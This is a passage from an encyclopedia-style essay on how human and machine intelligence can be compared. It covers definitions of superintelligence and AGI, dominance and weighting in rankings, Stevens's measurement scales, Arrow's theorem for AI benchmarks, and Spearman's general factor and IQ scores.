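# Comparing the intelligence of humans and machines: levels, orderings and what they require

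## What people mean when they call a machine smarter than a human

Comparisons of human and machine intelligence rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems as below, level with or above people. Such rankings are about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, places this passage among the origins of the idea of artificial superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) recounts in *Superintelligence* that, since the 1940s, researchers have expected machines to match people in general intelligence. They have often predicted that this would happen in about twenty years, and the predicted date has receded by about a year every year.

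The rankings now matter in practice. Forecasters predict when they will come true, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, published that month, names the bill and reports several experts' rankings. In it, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who specialises in AI, says the new development is "the fact that we're getting so close to being outsmarted". His example of a clear case of superintelligence is an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people together. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, holds that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans".

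These two statements may not contradict each other, because "close" can mean close in years or close in ability, and a system well below people today could still pass them soon if progress is fast. Tegmark does not name the tasks on which machines are about to outsmart us. Mitchell does not name the capabilities that count as general, or say whether a machine would have to match an ordinary adult or a specialist in each. Neither says how large the gap is. Tegmark's example also compares machines with humanity as a whole, which is a much higher standard than any one person. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution is a little more specific, enough that someone could start to test his claim. He expects AI to need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively, and he names multitasking as a skill in which people still lead.

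"Super intelligence" can also be a label that doesn't compare machines to humans. In September 2026 President Trump proposed it as a new name for AI in general, which would include email spam filters. Business Today noted that his administration had not yet defined the term.

### Definitions that turn a comparison into a level

The earliest definition that people still quote comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good calls a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that such a machine would design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities.

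The later term is superintelligence, and its best-known definitions are Bostrom's. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The now-standard wording, from his 2014 book, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book also has a second wording, which Wilks quotes and Bostrom concedes is vague, about intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in single domains such as arithmetic and chess, so a pocket calculator would otherwise be a candidate.

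In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

These definitions appear below alongside two others. One, quoted by CBS News, comes from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The other is the definition of "human-level machine intelligence" used in a series of expert surveys that Bostrom reports.

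| Term | Whom the machine must match or beat | On what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
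| Human-level machine intelligence (expert surveys) | A typical human | Most human professions | At least as well |
| AI (Chalmers) | An average human | Intelligence as such | At least as much |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | Intelligence as such | Any margin |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | Intelligence as such | As far as that human exceeds a mouse |

The third column matters most. Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute compare machines and humans activity by activity, so their definitions do not strictly require intelligence to be a quantity that systems have more or less of. A machine that outperformed every human at every activity would qualify without needing an overall score. Chalmers's definitions do require such a quantity. He writes that unless intelligence exists and "can be compared between systems", the notion of an AI+ or an AI++ "does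 not even make sense". He proceeds on what he calls a simplifying assumption, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to arbitrary systems.

He also gives reasons someone might reject the assumption. There may be no single property that deserves to be called intelligence, a notion that works among humans may not extend to machines, or abilities that go together in people may not go together in artificial systems. An intelligence explosion is a runaway series of machines, each designing a more intelligent successor. Later in the paper, he rebuilds his argument for one using specific capacities instead.

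The definitions also give different results for some machines. Suppose a system has a higher overall intelligence than any living person, on whatever measure Chalmers has in mind, but writes worse poetry than the best poets. It is AI+ but not ultraintelligent, because the "any man" in Good's definition is in effect a composite of the strongest human in each activity. Good's machine has to beat the best poet at poetry and the best mathematician at mathematics, even though these are different people.

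Writers also disagree about whether greater speed makes a system more intelligent. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as conceptually independent, so a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. In his book, Bostrom counts speed as one of three forms of superintelligence. A faithful computer emulation of an ordinary person's brain, running a thousand times faster than the original, would stay at the lowest level of Chalmers's scale but seems to qualify as superintelligence on Bostrom's terms. Wilks agrees with Chalmers at least in part, pointing out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent.

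Bostrom's other two forms, collective and quality superintelligence, also raise problems. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. In 1998 Bostrom had ruled out companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community). A quality superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of that part of the book, can do intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". This is hard to reconcile with exceeding humans in virtually all domains unless the tasks that only the machine can do are given most of the weight, and the definition does not specify how to weight them.

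The phrase "better at everything" can't be taken literally, because nothing can far surpass a competent adult at noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, therefore grades machines one domain at a time, in ascending order, as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time, and than most people all of the time), strongly superhuman, or optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence is then a system in one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. This definition allows for games that people can already play perfectly, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide cognition into domains, so whether a machine with one weak spot qualifies depends on whether that weak spot counts as a domain.

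The lower levels are defined no more precisely. Respondents to the surveys were asked about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". An adult with no medical training would be a hopeless surgeon, so the bar is very low if "typical human" means any ordinary adult and rather high if it means a typical member of each profession. Some of the AI researchers whose published interviews Bostrom mentions thought the notion of a "human level" ill-defined or misleading. He nonetheless compares progress to a train that may not even slow down at "Humanville Station", a persuasive image that assumes intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

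### Tasks, capabilities and profiles

A more exact comparison requires fixed meanings for a few ordinary words. A task is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as proving a given theorem or booking a flight within a budget. A performance is what a system did on one occasion. A capability is what it can do on a kind of task under stated conditions, whether or not it has done so yet. Chalmers gives a serviceable test for both people and machines: whoever has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He admits that the boundary is not sharp. A system that fails for lack of resources may have a capability that it could not show, or it may never have had it.

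The gap between performance and capability can be wide. IBM's program Watson beat the two strongest human champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so a table of game-playing programs in Bostrom rates it "superhuman" at the game. Wilks credits the win largely to the buzzer, which Watson could always press first because it had no nerves between brain and hand. If he is right, the win still showed that Watson could answer quiz questions under rules that reward a fast button press. It is much weaker evidence that Watson knew more than its opponents or understood the clues better, and a rule that imposed the same delay on every contestant might have changed the result.

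A skill is a capability for one kind of task, acquired through training, practice or programming. Playing chess is a skill for both a grandmaster and a chess engine. A capability profile lists a system's capabilities across many kinds of task without combining them into one number. Good compared machines with people in this way. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gives the machine the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and man the advantage in imagination. This comparison doesn't establish which is smarter overall, because that depends on how much weight imagination is given relative to calculation.

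The same table of games shows that comparisons between humans and machines can depend on how narrowly a task is defined. Bostrom rates bridge programs as equal to the best human players and Go programs, as of 2012, as very strong amateurs. The entry for poker is "varied", because programs were slightly behind the best humans at full-ring Texas hold 'em but better than all humans at some other variants. Whether machines were better at poker therefore depended on the variant. Each row also describes a different program, so no single machine had all the abilities listed in the table.

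Narrow AI is a system that is capable in only a small range of tasks. Business Today gives the example of an AI that discovers a drug faster than human researchers but is of little use for anything else. Bostrom judged in 2014 that essentially all AI systems then in use were narrow, but the general-purpose chatbots of 2026 are not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine about as capable as a human over a broad range of cognitive tasks. Authors differ on how capable and how broad such a machine must be, and several have proposed graded schemes. Business Today describes a sequence from narrow AI through increasingly general AI and human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, but notes that this is "not really a standardised technical benchmark".

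### Whether, more, and how much more

Debates about machine intelligence often treat three questions as one: whether a machine is intelligent at all, whether it is more intelligent than a human, and how much more. Turing's 1951 sentence contains the first two, in the condition "if a machine can think" and the comparison "more intelligently than we do". The first question has a long literature. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, whom Chalmers answers, argued that even a successful emulation of a human brain might have no mind and no intelligence, because it could match our behaviour while lacking understanding or consciousness.

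Chalmers sets this dispute aside by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. He does so because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent. Bostrom likewise left open in 1998 whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences. Here, too, whether one system is more intelligent than another, and by how much, is judged by what the systems do and can do.

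The stipulation has a drawback for people who think that understanding is part of what the word means. Wilks complains that Watson did not understand the texts it searched. Under a behavioural standard, this complaint settles nothing until someone turns it into a prediction about a task that would reveal the lack of understanding, such as answering a question whose answer no document states. That requirement seems reasonable, because most complaints of this kind imply such predictions, and the predictions are easier to check than the complaint.

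Knowing that a machine is smarter than a human is also different from knowing how much smarter it is. Someone can be sure that one hill is higher than another without knowing the difference in metres. Chalmers's AI and AI+ need only an order, in which the machine ranks level with or above a certain person. His AI++ also needs distances, because it compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse. The words "far", "much", "greatly" and "significantly" in the other definitions also imply a distance, but give no unit.

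Everyone agrees that humans are more intelligent than mice, and nobody asks for a list of tasks first. This is evidence that some comparisons between very different minds hold under almost any reasonable meaning of the word "intelligent". People agree easily in this case because humans are far ahead on nearly everything they care about when they use the word. When each side leads on some things, the answer depends on which meaning is used. Tegmark and Mitchell are arguing about machines of this kind, whose abilities look uneven compared with a person's.

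People can interpret the sentence "this system is more intelligent than a human" in different ways. One reader may compare the system with the median adult on school examinations, and another may compare it with the best specialist in a field on a year of independent research. A third may allow the machine a thousand copies of itself and the human a library and a week. The three could reach different verdicts while agreeing on the facts. Before the sentence can be true or false, they must specify at least the tasks, the humans used for comparison, and the resources each side is allowed.

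## What an ordering of intelligence has to satisfy

Once people have agreed on the tasks, the humans and the resources, they can test each system and record its scores. They still need a rule for deciding from those scores which system is more intelligent. Three imaginary systems, each marked out of 100 on three tasks, show how much the verdict depends on the rule.

| System | Mathematics | Writing | Planning |
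|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 90 |

### Rankings with gaps

A ranking by intelligence uses the relation "at least as intelligent as". The relation is transitive if X is at least as intelligent as Z whenever X is at least as intelligent as Y and Y is at least as intelligent as Z. It is complete if, for any two systems X and Y, X is at least as intelligent as Y, Y is at least as intelligent as X, or both. A ranking with both properties is a total order, which may contain ties. A partial order is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked.

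Giving every system a single score puts the systems in a total order, because any two numbers can be compared and the comparisons never form a cycle. Conversely, if a finite group of systems has a total order, we can number them from lowest to highest. Saying that every system has a level of intelligence therefore assumes at least a total order.

Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that comparison is more fundamental than measurement. If we can measure a property properly, we can compare any two things that have it. But being able to compare things doesn't mean we can measure them, because the comparison may cover only some pairs, or the property may have no natural unit. His example is NARS, a reasoning system designed to adapt when it is short of knowledge and computing resources. Other things being equal, he would call one version of NARS more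 intelligent than another if it had a more expressive internal language, more rules of inference or more ways to sense and act. He expects such comparisons to give only a partial order, because the outcome of some will still depend on the environment and the tasks.

For those who want a number, Wang suggests the percentage of the other compared systems that a system surpasses, which he calls its "IQ". He concedes that this number will change as people add systems to the comparison. That is a serious weakness if the number is meant to describe the system itself. A system that surpasses 50 of 100 others has an IQ of 50, and adding 100 weaker programs to the comparison raises it to 75.

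The least controversial way to rank systems is by dominance. X dominates Y if X does at least as well as Y on every task considered and better on at least one. Dominance is transitive, and it requires no view about how much each task matters. But it cannot rank A, B and C, because each beats each of the others on at least one task.

An unranked pair is different from a tie. If A and B were tied, one extra point on each task would put A ahead. But raising A's scores to 91, 31 and 61 still doesn't make it dominate B, which remains far better at writing. Once each of two systems leads on some task, adding more tasks can't make one dominate the other. Even humans don't dominate mice if the tasks include telling odours apart.

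### How often one system wins everything

Suppose two systems are evenly matched on each of ten tasks, ties cannot occur, and the results on different tasks are independent. The chance that the first system wins all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The second has the same chance, so the chance that either dominates the other is 1 in 512.

Correlation between tasks makes it much more likely that one system dominates the other. Suppose the gap between the two systems on each of the ten tasks is the sum of a general part, which is the same on every task, and a specific part, which varies independently from task to task. If both parts come from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, the gaps on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The first system wins every task only if the general part outweighs the most unfavourable of the ten specific parts. By symmetry, the chance of this is the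 same as the chance that the general part is the largest of eleven independent draws from one distribution, which is 1 in 11. The chance that either system dominates is therefore 2 in 11, or about 18%, which is roughly 93 times the chance for independent tasks.

People's scores on different mental tests correlate, and the general factor summarises this correlation. Dominance between two people on a short list of tests is therefore more likely than 1 in 512 suggests. The chance still falls as the list grows, reaching 2 in 101 for 100 tasks with the same correlation of 0.5. These figures are for evenly matched systems, and a large general advantage makes dominance much more likely.

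### Any verdict short of dominance depends on weights

When neither system dominates, ranking them requires trading one task off against another, usually by giving each task a weight and adding up the weighted scores.

| Weights (mathematics, writing, planning) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 67.5 | 60 | 52.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 60 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 60 | 52.5 | 67.5 |

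Whenever two systems each lead on some task, we can likewise choose positive weights that put either one first. Suppose X leads Y by *d* points on one task, and Y's largest lead on any other task is *m*. If we give the first task a weight of 1 − *e* and share the remaining weight *e* among the other tasks in any way, X gains (1 − *e*)*d* on the first task and loses at most *em* on the rest. X therefore comes first whenever *e* is smaller than *d*/(*d* + *m*), and there is always such an *e* because *d* and *m* are both positive. Swapping the two systems gives weights that put Y first. For example, A leads B by 30 in mathematics and B leads A by 60 in writing, so A is certain to come first once mathematics has more than two-thirds of the weight.

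If X dominates Y, by contrast, no positive weights can put Y first, because Y does not outperform X on any task. Dominance therefore ranks X above Y exactly when every positive weighting does.

This result holds for pairs, but in a larger group an undominated system may be unable to come first under any weights. Suppose three systems score (90, 0), (0, 90) and (40, 40) on two tasks. None dominates another. Under any weighted average, one of the two specialists scores at least 45, so the all-rounder, which always scores 40, never comes first.

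People who disagree about the weights can still agree about some pairs. In the three-system example, A beats B whenever writing has less than a third of the weight, B beats C whenever planning has less than a third, and A beats C whenever mathematics has more than a third. If people agree only that mathematics deserves more than a third and planning less than a third, then A and B both rank above C, but the order of A and B is undetermined. This partial order ranks more pairs than dominance does, and it seems a realistic model of how people compare minds. Some proposals fix the weights with a formula, as Legg and Hutter do by giving simpler environments more weight, but the choice of formula then has to be defended.

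Every reasonable person might accept a range of weights within which the ranking of A and B changes. Philosophers have discussed the same problem for words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which also combine several dimensions. Some treat the comparison as incomplete, meaning that neither system is at least as intelligent as the other, while others treat it as vague, meaning that one is at least as intelligent as the other but it is indeterminate which. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, set out a theory that allows for both, though they favour vagueness.

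They imagine Bill, whose muscles and joints are in great shape but whose heart is mediocre, and a long series of possible Suzys. Each Suzy has slightly worse muscles and joints than Bill, and a slightly healthier heart than the Suzy before her. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point at which the Suzys stop being less healthy than Bill. The same would be true of a series of AI models if each wrote slightly better than the one before and all were slightly worse than some person at planning. On both views, then, a machine could go from clearly less intelligent than a person to clearly more intelligent without anyone being able to identify the model that overtook them.

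### How far ahead: ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Claims about the size of a lead need more than an order. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of what they need in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by how we can change the numbers while keeping them fit for their purpose.

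On an ordinal scale, we may change the values in any way that preserves their order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers show only which mineral is harder. On an interval scale, we may multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. This keeps equal differences equal but can move the zero. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 10 °C, since the same two days are at 68 °F and 50 °F. On a ratio scale, such as length, we may only multiply by a positive constant, so "twice as long" stays true in any unit.

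A claim about intelligence therefore makes sense on a scale only if it stays true after every change that the scale permits. Suppose someone scores a mouse at 10, a person at 50 and a machine at 80. The person is 40 points above the mouse and the machine is only 30 points above the person, so the machine falls short of Chalmers's AI++, which must be at least as far above us as we are above mice. Squaring the scores keeps the order but changes the values to 100, 2,500 and 6,400, so the machine's lead over the person (3,900) is now larger than the person's lead over the mouse (2,400). If the scale is only ordinal, the squared scores are as correct as the original ones, so the machine has no definite distance from the person.

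| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This machine is smarter than this person | An order that ranks this pair |
| Every system has a level of intelligence | A total order |
| The machine is as far above us as we are above mice | Comparable differences (an interval scale) |
| The machine is ten times as intelligent as a person | Comparable differences and a true zero (a ratio scale) |

The same kind of rescaling can turn growth that speeds up into growth that slows down, which is a problem for some versions of the intelligence explosion argument.

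Stevens lists scales of intelligence among his examples of ordinal scales. He thinks it is useful for testers to try to approximate an interval scale, and that they don't need to define zero intelligence. They can do without a zero because the people they compare all have a good deal of intelligence and differ by relatively little. But "ten times as intelligent" requires a true zero, and a score of zero on a test isn't one, because an easier test would put the zero somewhere else. "Ten times as fast at this task" is meaningful because time has a true zero, but it describes only one task.

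By Stevens's rules, averages should not be used on an ordinal scale because they assume equal intervals, but he grants that psychologists have often obtained fruitful results from them and only advises caution. That seems right for the weighted totals above. They can be useful summaries even if ten points don't mean exactly the same everywhere, but a close result between two systems deserves little trust.

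### The averaging rule matters as well

Even people who agree on the weights can disagree about how to average. If one system scores 90 and 20 on two tasks and another scores 50 on both, the first has the higher arithmetic mean, by 55 to 50. But it has the lower geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two scores), by 42.4 to 50.

The arithmetic and geometric means differ in which improvements they count as equal. A rise from 20 to 30 on one task increases the arithmetic mean as much as a rise from 80 to 90 on another. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so doubling a score from 20 to 40 has the same effect as doubling one from 45 to 90, and the same gain in points counts for more on a weak task.

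The rules also need different kinds of scale. An arithmetic mean needs a common unit, so that a point on one task is worth a known number of points on another. The geometric mean doesn't, because multiplying all the scores on one task by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does need a true zero on each task. Adding 100 to every score in the example gives the uneven system 190 and 120 and the other system 150 and 150. The uneven system then wins on the geometric mean too, by 151 to 150.

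The rule used to combine domain scores has a large effect on published scores for AI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models in ten cognitive domains, where 100 in every domain would count as AGI. On the arithmetic mean, GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 58. On the geometric mean, they score 0 and 16. Both score 0 on the harmonic mean, which penalises weak domains even more. GPT-4 does not rank above GPT-5 under any of these rules, but GPT-5's apparent progress towards AGI ranges from more than half to little or none.

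GPT-5's overall score of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes an ordinary geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive constant, but a constant a thousand times larger would roughly double GPT-5's overall score.

Fourati wants a stricter rule because he thinks cognitive abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so brilliance in one domain can't make up for the absence of another. His measure averages the results of all the rules between the arithmetic and harmonic means, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He adds that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. The argument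 about dependence is better, but it applies mainly to work that uses several abilities together, such as a long project that requires both reasoning and memory. If the tasks are separate jobs, it isn't obvious that being useless at one should cancel being superb at another.

### Counting wins, and Arrow's theorem

Counting wins, which uses only the order of the systems on each task, can also fail to produce an ordering. For example, if systems A, B and C are compared on mathematics, writing and planning, A may beat B in mathematics and planning, B may beat C in mathematics and writing, and C may beat A in writing and planning. The relation then isn't transitive, so no assignment of levels can reproduce it. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785, with voters in place of tasks.

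Real AI systems produce such cycles too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. For formal logic, it compares three older models on accuracy, response time and length of output, counting faster and shorter answers as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The paper reports at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, few people would call a short answer a sign of intelligence, so these cycles mostly reflect a trade-off between quality and efficiency.

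One common remedy is to count each system's wins over all opponents on all tasks, which always produces a ranking. A, B and C then tie with three wins each. Suppose B's developer enters a second version of B that is worse on every task, with scores of 50, 80 and 20. B gains three wins against the new version, A gains two and C gains one. B now leads with six wins to A's five and C's four, although A, B and C are as good as before. Such reversals are common in practice. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

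The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test AI models. Tasks take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. If a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, and uses only the ranking of the models on each task, no rule can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet these four conditions:

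- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- A model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two, whatever other models are present.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Comparing models two at a time, and ranking higher the one that does better on more tasks, satisfies all four conditions. But it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Ranking models by their wins over all opponents avoids cycles but violates the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

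The three systems show roughly why the conditions clash. A group of tasks is decisive if any system that leads on all of them ranks higher overall. A leads B in mathematics and planning, and B leads C in mathematics and writing. If both pairs of tasks are decisive, A must rank above C by transitivity. But A leads C only in mathematics, so mathematics has to be decisive by itself, which makes it the dictator.

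Performance on a single task is a poor measure of intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for every agent in a deterministic environment, one with no element of chance, there is another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the first agent's actions in order, and earns the same reward. A test in one such environment therefore can't distinguish a capable agent from one that replays a fixed sequence of actions.

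With infinitely many environments, decisive groups can keep overlapping without ever shrinking to a single environment. Alexander uses this to define a comparison of agents that is transitive and has no dictator. It relies on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that determines, for every set of environments, whether that set or everything outside it is decisive. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but they cannot construct an example, so no one could use this comparison to rank two actual systems.

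A more practical solution is to drop the fourth condition. Real tasks don't rank models in every conceivable way, and Gordienko and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to require a benchmark to handle every combination of rankings. In the example, each of the three systems comes last on some task. If, among any three systems, at least one never came last, the majority verdicts could not form a cycle. This holds, for example, when the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction.

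In the MMLU data, majority counting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of the cases examined, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, which is unsurprising because they were nearly identical ways of marking the same answers. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent in 81% of cases. On OpenML, another collection of machine-learning tests, only 40 of the 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking. It is an empirical question whether the tasks in a broad test of intelligence would agree as well as the measures in MMLU.

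### What changes when scores carry more than rank

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, because an average depends on the size of each lead. Suppose A's mathematics score rises from 90 to 99. The three systems keep the same ranks on every task, but A's average rises to 63, which moves it from a tie into first place. Averaging therefore violates the independence condition as Zhang and Hardt state it, in terms of ranks.

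The version in D'Ambrosio and Hedden shows more clearly what has failed. They separate independence from a background assumption that scores carry only an order within each dimension and that sizes can't be compared across dimensions. They also state independence in terms of the scores themselves. A weighted average satisfies this form of independence, because the comparison of A with B depends only on their scores, so a weaker variant of B can't change it. It also gives a total order, respects unanimity, accepts any set of scores and, if every weight is positive, has no dictator. However, it drops the assumption that only rank matters.

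There are good reasons to give up that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that someone who evaluates alternatives, as opposed to counting votes, may be justified in using more than ordinal information, and may even need to. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, similarly points out that testers have the raw measurements and so don't need to reduce them to ranks.

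But the raw measurements help only if a gap on one task means something comparable to a gap on another. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) cautions that test problems may differ in scale and difficulty, in which case the size of a gap tells us little, and it reports partial rankings instead of placing every algorithm in a single order. This problem is especially serious when comparing human and machine intelligence. A ten-mark gap in mathematics might separate two schoolchildren or two professors, and the marks don't show how much better at writing a system must be to make up for scoring ten marks lower. Some dimensions are also measured on different types of scale, a problem that *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses for concepts such as welfare and biodiversity. For example, the time an AI system takes is on a ratio scale, while a reader's ranking of its essays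 is only ordinal.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much this matters in seven benchmarks that average scores. They made changes that keep the models in the same order on each task, such as replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task, so it counts for less in the average, and the overall ranking can shift substantially. They also added irrelevant models to eleven benchmarks that combine ranks. In both groups, the more differently the tasks ranked the models, the more easily an irrelevant change could alter the final ranking. A benchmark can be very stable if its tasks are nearly identical, but then it measures little more than one ability. A test of general intelligence needs varied tasks, and if those tasks rank the systems differently, its overall ranking is likely to be among the least stable.

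## General intelligence in human test scores

Human test scores suit a single ranking unusually well because people tend to rank similarly on different mental tests. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at arithmetic, continuing patterns and repeating lists of digits. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 for children's results in several school subjects and a test of telling musical pitches apart. His table gives the correlation between each pair of measures, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

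| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note that this pattern appears in various populations and doesn't depend on the exact nature of the tests.

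### Extracting one factor

Spearman proposed that every score has two parts. One comes from a general ability, *g*, that contributes to all the tests, and the other from an ability specific to that test. If we rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one, then

score on a test = loading × *g* + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the parts of the scores specific to each test are unrelated to *g* and to one another, two tests have only *g* in common, so their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

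This lets us calculate a test's loading from the correlations among three tests. For Classics, we multiply its correlations with French and English, then divide by the correlation between French and English. This gives the square of the loading, 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.97, so the loading is 0.98. Using maths and music instead gives a loading of 0.93. The answers differ because real data never fit the model exactly. Factor analysis is a family of methods for choosing the loadings that best fit the whole table, and the loadings in the last row reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06.

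Squaring a test's loading on *g* gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. This share averages 63% across Spearman's six measures, but 40% to 50% is more common for modern tests. In a Scottish sample that took the eleven subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, loadings ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 and the average share was 48%.

People with higher *g* still often do worse on a particular test than people with lower *g*. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher *g* will do better about 70% of the time on a test with a loading of 0.6, and about 80% of the time on a test with a loading of 0.8.

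A single factor doesn't fully explain the correlations between tests, either. The psychologist Cyril Burt showed with more data that some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on that factor predict. By 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted additional factors for groups of similar tests, and many modern models place *g* above several such factors.

Two of the best-known abilities are fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which reflects what they have learned. Fluid ability declines with age while crystallised ability grows (Pothos and Widdows, 2025, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*). Whether someone becomes more or less intelligent between 30 and 60 therefore depends on how much weight each ability is given.

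### IQ is a rank within a population

An IQ score ranks a person's performance on a set of tests against other people's. Test-makers set the median performance of a standardisation sample to 100, as Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* explains. Most also set the standard deviation to 15, so a person who scores 115 has done better than about 84% of the population the sample represents.

Like other test scores, IQ has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. The scale also has a practical upper limit. An IQ of 200 would be 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. Only about one person in 76 billion would score that high, and about 8 billion people are alive, so giving a machine an IQ of 200 can't describe its rank among living people.

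*g* is relative in the same way, because it summarises differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no *g*, however intelligent they were. We can estimate where people stand on *g* compared with one another, but not how much *g* any of them has.

A machine can still take the test, and we can count how many people it outscored. A person's count supports predictions about many other tasks because human abilities tend to be correlated, but a machine's count supports no such predictions until someone has shown that the machine's abilities are correlated too. Imagine a program that repeats digits 30 standard deviations better than the average person but is two standard deviations below average on the other ten Wechsler subtests. Its average would be 0.9 standard deviations above the human mean. Capping the score for each subtest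 would prevent this absurd result without changing what the program can do.

### Why the scores correlate

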